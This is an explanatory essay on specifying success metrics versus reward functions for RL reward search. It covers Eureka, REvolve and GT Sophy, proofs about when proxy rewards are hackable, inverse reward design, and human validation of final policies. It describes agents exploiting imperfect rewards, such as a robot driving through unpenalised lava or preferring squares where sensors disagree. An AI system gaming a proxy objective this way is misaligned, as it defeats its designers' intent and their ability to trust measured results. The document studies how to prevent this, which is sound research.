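Users also have more freedom in choosing R than in choosing F, because F defines the task and R affects how well the agent learns it. Michel Ma and colleagues measured how closely each reward from their search tracked GT Sophy's expert-written reward. They found that this closeness had almost no relation to how well the resulting driver placed (a correlation of −0.18), so quite different rewards can train similarly good drivers.

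### Opening a cabinet

For the cabinet task, Eureka's metric compares one position with one threshold. A reward has to guide the arm to reach the handle, grip it and then pull. The benchmark's designers supplied both the metric and a reward, but policies trained on that reward rarely met the metric's threshold.

A similar task in REvolve shows where the extra work lies. A five-fingered hand has to turn a latch and pull a door open. The expert-written reward combines:

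- a term for the distance between the palm and the handle
- a term for how far the door is from a right angle
- a penalty for fast joint movements
- bonuses of 2, 8 and 10 when the door passes 0.2, 1.0 and 1.35 radians.

Somebody had to choose ten numbers for this reward. F needs only the last threshold, 1.35 radians (about 77 degrees), to test whether the door is open. Hazra and colleagues also give more credit for opening the door sooner, from 1 for taking 50 steps down to 0.5 for taking 400, but a user who doesn't care about speed could leave out this adjustment.

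The objection fails for tasks like these because the user can state the result without knowing how a hand should achieve it. The search has to work out the rest. The metric can still be wrong, as several of the two-handed metrics were, but an error is easier to find in one comparison than in ten interacting numbers.

### Running like a human

Human-like running is harder to capture in a metric. The metric that Hazra and colleagues wrote by hand covers only speed and falling. Extending it to human-likeness would take the same work as writing a reward, because they would have to decide how the arms should swing, how far the trunk should lean and how long the strides should be, then weigh these against one another.

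Instead of writing a definition, an engineer could measure how much the humanoid's movements differ from recordings of human runners. But that measure gives a value at every step, so it could also serve as the reward, and searching for a reward would add less. For this task, the objection that a success metric only moves the specification problem is mostly right about metrics written as code.

The argument that a success metric only moves the specification problem is less convincing if people do the judging. REvolve's evaluators chose the better of two video clips without having to explain what natural running is. A person can act as the success metric F in this way, but not as the reward function R, because R is called too many times during training.

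Even the crude metric, which measured speed and falls rather than how human-like the running was, seems to have helped the search find a reward that produced more human-like running. When new evaluators compared the final humanoids, the one from the search guided by this metric got a rating of 1514, against 1407 for the one trained on the expert-written reward. At that difference, people would prefer the first about 65% of the time. This comes from only two runs of the search, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

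In all three of REvolve's tasks, the searches guided by people also scored higher on the hand-written metrics than the searches guided by those metrics. Hazra and colleagues suggest that speed alone, or the number of steps to success, gives the language model too little information about what to improve. In the driving task, where the metric covers collisions, speed and distance, automatic feedback led to bigger improvements. So a metric with more parts may guide a search better, but it is also more like a reward and takes more work to write.

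### Racing with good sportsmanship

GT Sophy's reward has eight terms. The metric with which Michel Ma and colleagues tested their final drivers covers most of the same ground:

| Concern | GT Sophy's training reward | Final metric |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ahead | progress along the track; places gained from or lost to nearby cars | finishing place |
| Contact | a penalty for any collision with a car; a second penalty that depends on fault and the difference in velocity | total contact time within a limit |
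| Leaving the track | a penalty for time off course; a penalty for hitting a wall | total off-course time within a limit |
| Steering | a penalty for large changes; a penalty for frequent changes | not measured |

The metric is shorter than the reward function, but its author still has to make the difficult judgements about what counts as unfair contact and how much to allow. The metric replaces the reward's weights with limits, which are somewhat easier to choose. A user can say that two seconds of contact per race is too much without calculating how many places a second of contact is worth.

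But Michel Ma and colleagues took the limits from GT Sophy's driving, so the metric depended on an agent whose reward experts had already refined. This is close to circular, and a team working on a game without such an agent would have to set the limits some other way.

The driving task in REvolve is even less favourable to the metric. Hazra and colleagues list ten constants for F, two of which follow from the others. The expert-written reward, R, has six constants and four weights. Both aim for a speed of 9 to 10.5 metres per second and penalise distance from the intended path. Someone also had to choose how F weights speed and distance, which it does equally. The instructions to the language model also ask for smooth driving, but only R has a term for it. Writing F took about as much specification as writing R, and F still left out part of the task.

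### When can a metric rank two policies the wrong way round?

A metric can leave things out and still be safe to use, provided it never prefers the worse of two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

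J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected discounted totals under the two rewards. If one reward is the true objective and the other is its proxy, switching from one of these policies to the other raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, there are eight possible policies. The proxy undervalues a policy by at most one room, so it can tie two policies that the owner ranks differently, but it never reverses their order.

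The same two rewards become hackable if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first is worth 1 to the owner and 1 under the proxy. The second is worth 1.5 to the owner but only 0.5 under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that for some policy it includes every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Restricting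 the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, since those sets contain open sets too.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues conclude that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it and doesn't give every policy the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less) must not all lie on one line. This excludes sets of only two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line. If the true reward ranks one of the two higher, any proxy that gives them different scores is either equivalent to the true reward or reverses its ranking.

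The first theorem applies to training, which changes a policy's action probabilities in small steps, so F would almost always be hackable if the agent trained on it. The second result is closer to a search, which compares a finite set of policies, up to 400 per task in Eureka. An imperfect F might never put any two of those in the wrong order. This is a reason to use F only for selection, not for training.

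The second theorem proves only that a suitable proxy exists for a given set of policies. A user writes F before the policies exist, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular metric is safe. An unhackable metric also isn't necessarily useful. A metric that gave 0 to the worst of 400 policies and 1 to all the others would never rank a worse policy above a better one, but it couldn't identify the best policy.

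In another way, the definition requires too much. It covers all 79,800 pairs among 400 policies, but a mistake about two bad ones hardly matters if the top-ranked policy is good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" as a definition of a reasonable proxy, and Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as arguably too strict. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lead to hacking.

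The theorems also assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. But robot simulators have continuous positions and speeds, and many metrics, such as the number of successes in a row or a running score that drops to 0 after any fall, aren't sums of per-step scores. The theorems are therefore better as a guide to what can go wrong with F in a real search than as a guarantee.

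### Treating the metric as evidence

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what its author wants, not as a definition of it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with only grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it. A reward that forbids lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so her choice of reward doesn't show whether she minds lava.

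The paper's central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind:

P(written reward | true goal, setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected value, according to the true goal, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that setting. A higher β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into probabilities for the possible true goals, given what the designer wrote.

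Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the fitness function as the true goal, so applying their method to F takes it one level higher. In the kettle task, for example, F tests only whether the spout is near the bucket. Suppose the author could have written either this distance metric or one that measures the water in the bucket. Suppose also that β is 5, a success is worth 1, and a search picks at random between behaviours with the same score.

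| Behaviours the author considered | Chance of writing the distance metric if only the spout's position matters | Chance of writing it if the water matters |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle left on the table; kettle brought over and poured | 50% | 50% |
| The same two, and a full kettle held upright at the bucket | 50% | 8% |

In the first row, both metrics favor pouring, so the author has no reason to prefer either. In the second row, pouring and holding the kettle upright score the same on the distance metric. Using that metric would lead to pouring only half the time, so it is worth 0.5 to an author who cares about the water, while counting the water would be worth 1. The 8% is e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^5).

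If both goals were equally likely beforehand, there would be an 87% probability that an author who had considered all three behaviours and still wrote the distance metric cared only about the spout. If the author had considered only the first two behaviours, that probability would stay at 50%. We could then learn almost nothing from a high score for a robot that holds the kettle upright, because the author never had that behaviour in mind.

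In tests on small grid maps, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot combined this kind of inference with cautious planning and avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors' readings of the terrain matched during training but differed on some squares later. A robot that took the reward literally went to those squares, while theirs went to a target that both sensors confirmed. Spout position and poured water are similar, since they occur together in the cases an author is likely to imagine, but one occurs without the other in a case the author missed.

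A reward search should therefore look for policies on which plausible metrics disagree and show them to the user. LEARN-Opt takes a majority vote among three metrics, which discards this information. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) takes another approach, in which designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and the method combines them as evidence about one underlying goal. The paper reports that this reduces the designers' work and improves performance. A user could similarly write one test for a full kettle and another for a nearly empty one, which might remind them of the water.

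Neither approach removes the need for a person to think about the goal. Inverse reward design needs a set of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each one is. If nobody includes "water in the bucket" in that set, the inference can't find it. The method also requires information about which situations the metric's author considered, and people who write metrics rarely record this.

### Who checks the checker?

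When a model-written metric or a judge model replaces a hand-written metric, someone still has to check that the replacement works. Cardenoso and Caarls checked LEARN-Opt's metrics against their own hand-written ones. They took the threshold in their cabinet metric from the original task description, so their check depended on someone's earlier decision about when a cabinet counts as open.

The chain is longer in Gran Turismo. People checked the judge model, and the final drivers were evaluated with a hand-written metric that used limits from GT Sophy. Michel Ma and colleagues say that human experts typically judge the sportsmanship of agents meant for release.

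Hazra and colleagues compared a reward search guided by people with the same search guided by a metric, and used both people and metrics to evaluate the results. In all three tasks, both evaluations favored the search guided by people. Either evaluation could be wrong, but they probably have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

In practice, these chains end with people who look at behaviour and decide whether to accept it, or with a rule that someone wrote earlier. The regress isn't infinite, because the last person doesn't have to write a rule that someone else must check. That person can also watch just a few dozen attempts by one final policy, whereas a metric has to rank hundreds of policies consistently. If 10% of the attempts F accepted from that policy were actually failures, a person who watched 30 randomly chosen accepted attempts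 would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure.

That calculation assumes the person recognises the mistake when they see it. A video may not show how hard a robot presses on someone's arm, and rare failures may not occur in 30 attempts. Selection also makes mistakes more likely in the winning policy than in a typical one, so the person should watch the winner. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use a learned reward to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validate the policy before deployment.

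The final check may also change the goal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer knows the true reward implicitly, even if they can't write it down. Michel Ma and colleagues instead describe users who refine their idea of the best policy only by watching what agents do. Someone who sees a humanoid hop on one foot may realise only then that they mind hopping, so even a skilled author could not have included that preference in a metric written before the search.

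The last check is firmer for some tasks than for others. Almost everyone will agree on whether a cabinet is open. In Gran Turismo, two people who watched the same pair of drivers agreed on the better one only about 79% of the time. Whoever writes a metric for sportsmanship has to decide how to settle some of those disagreements.
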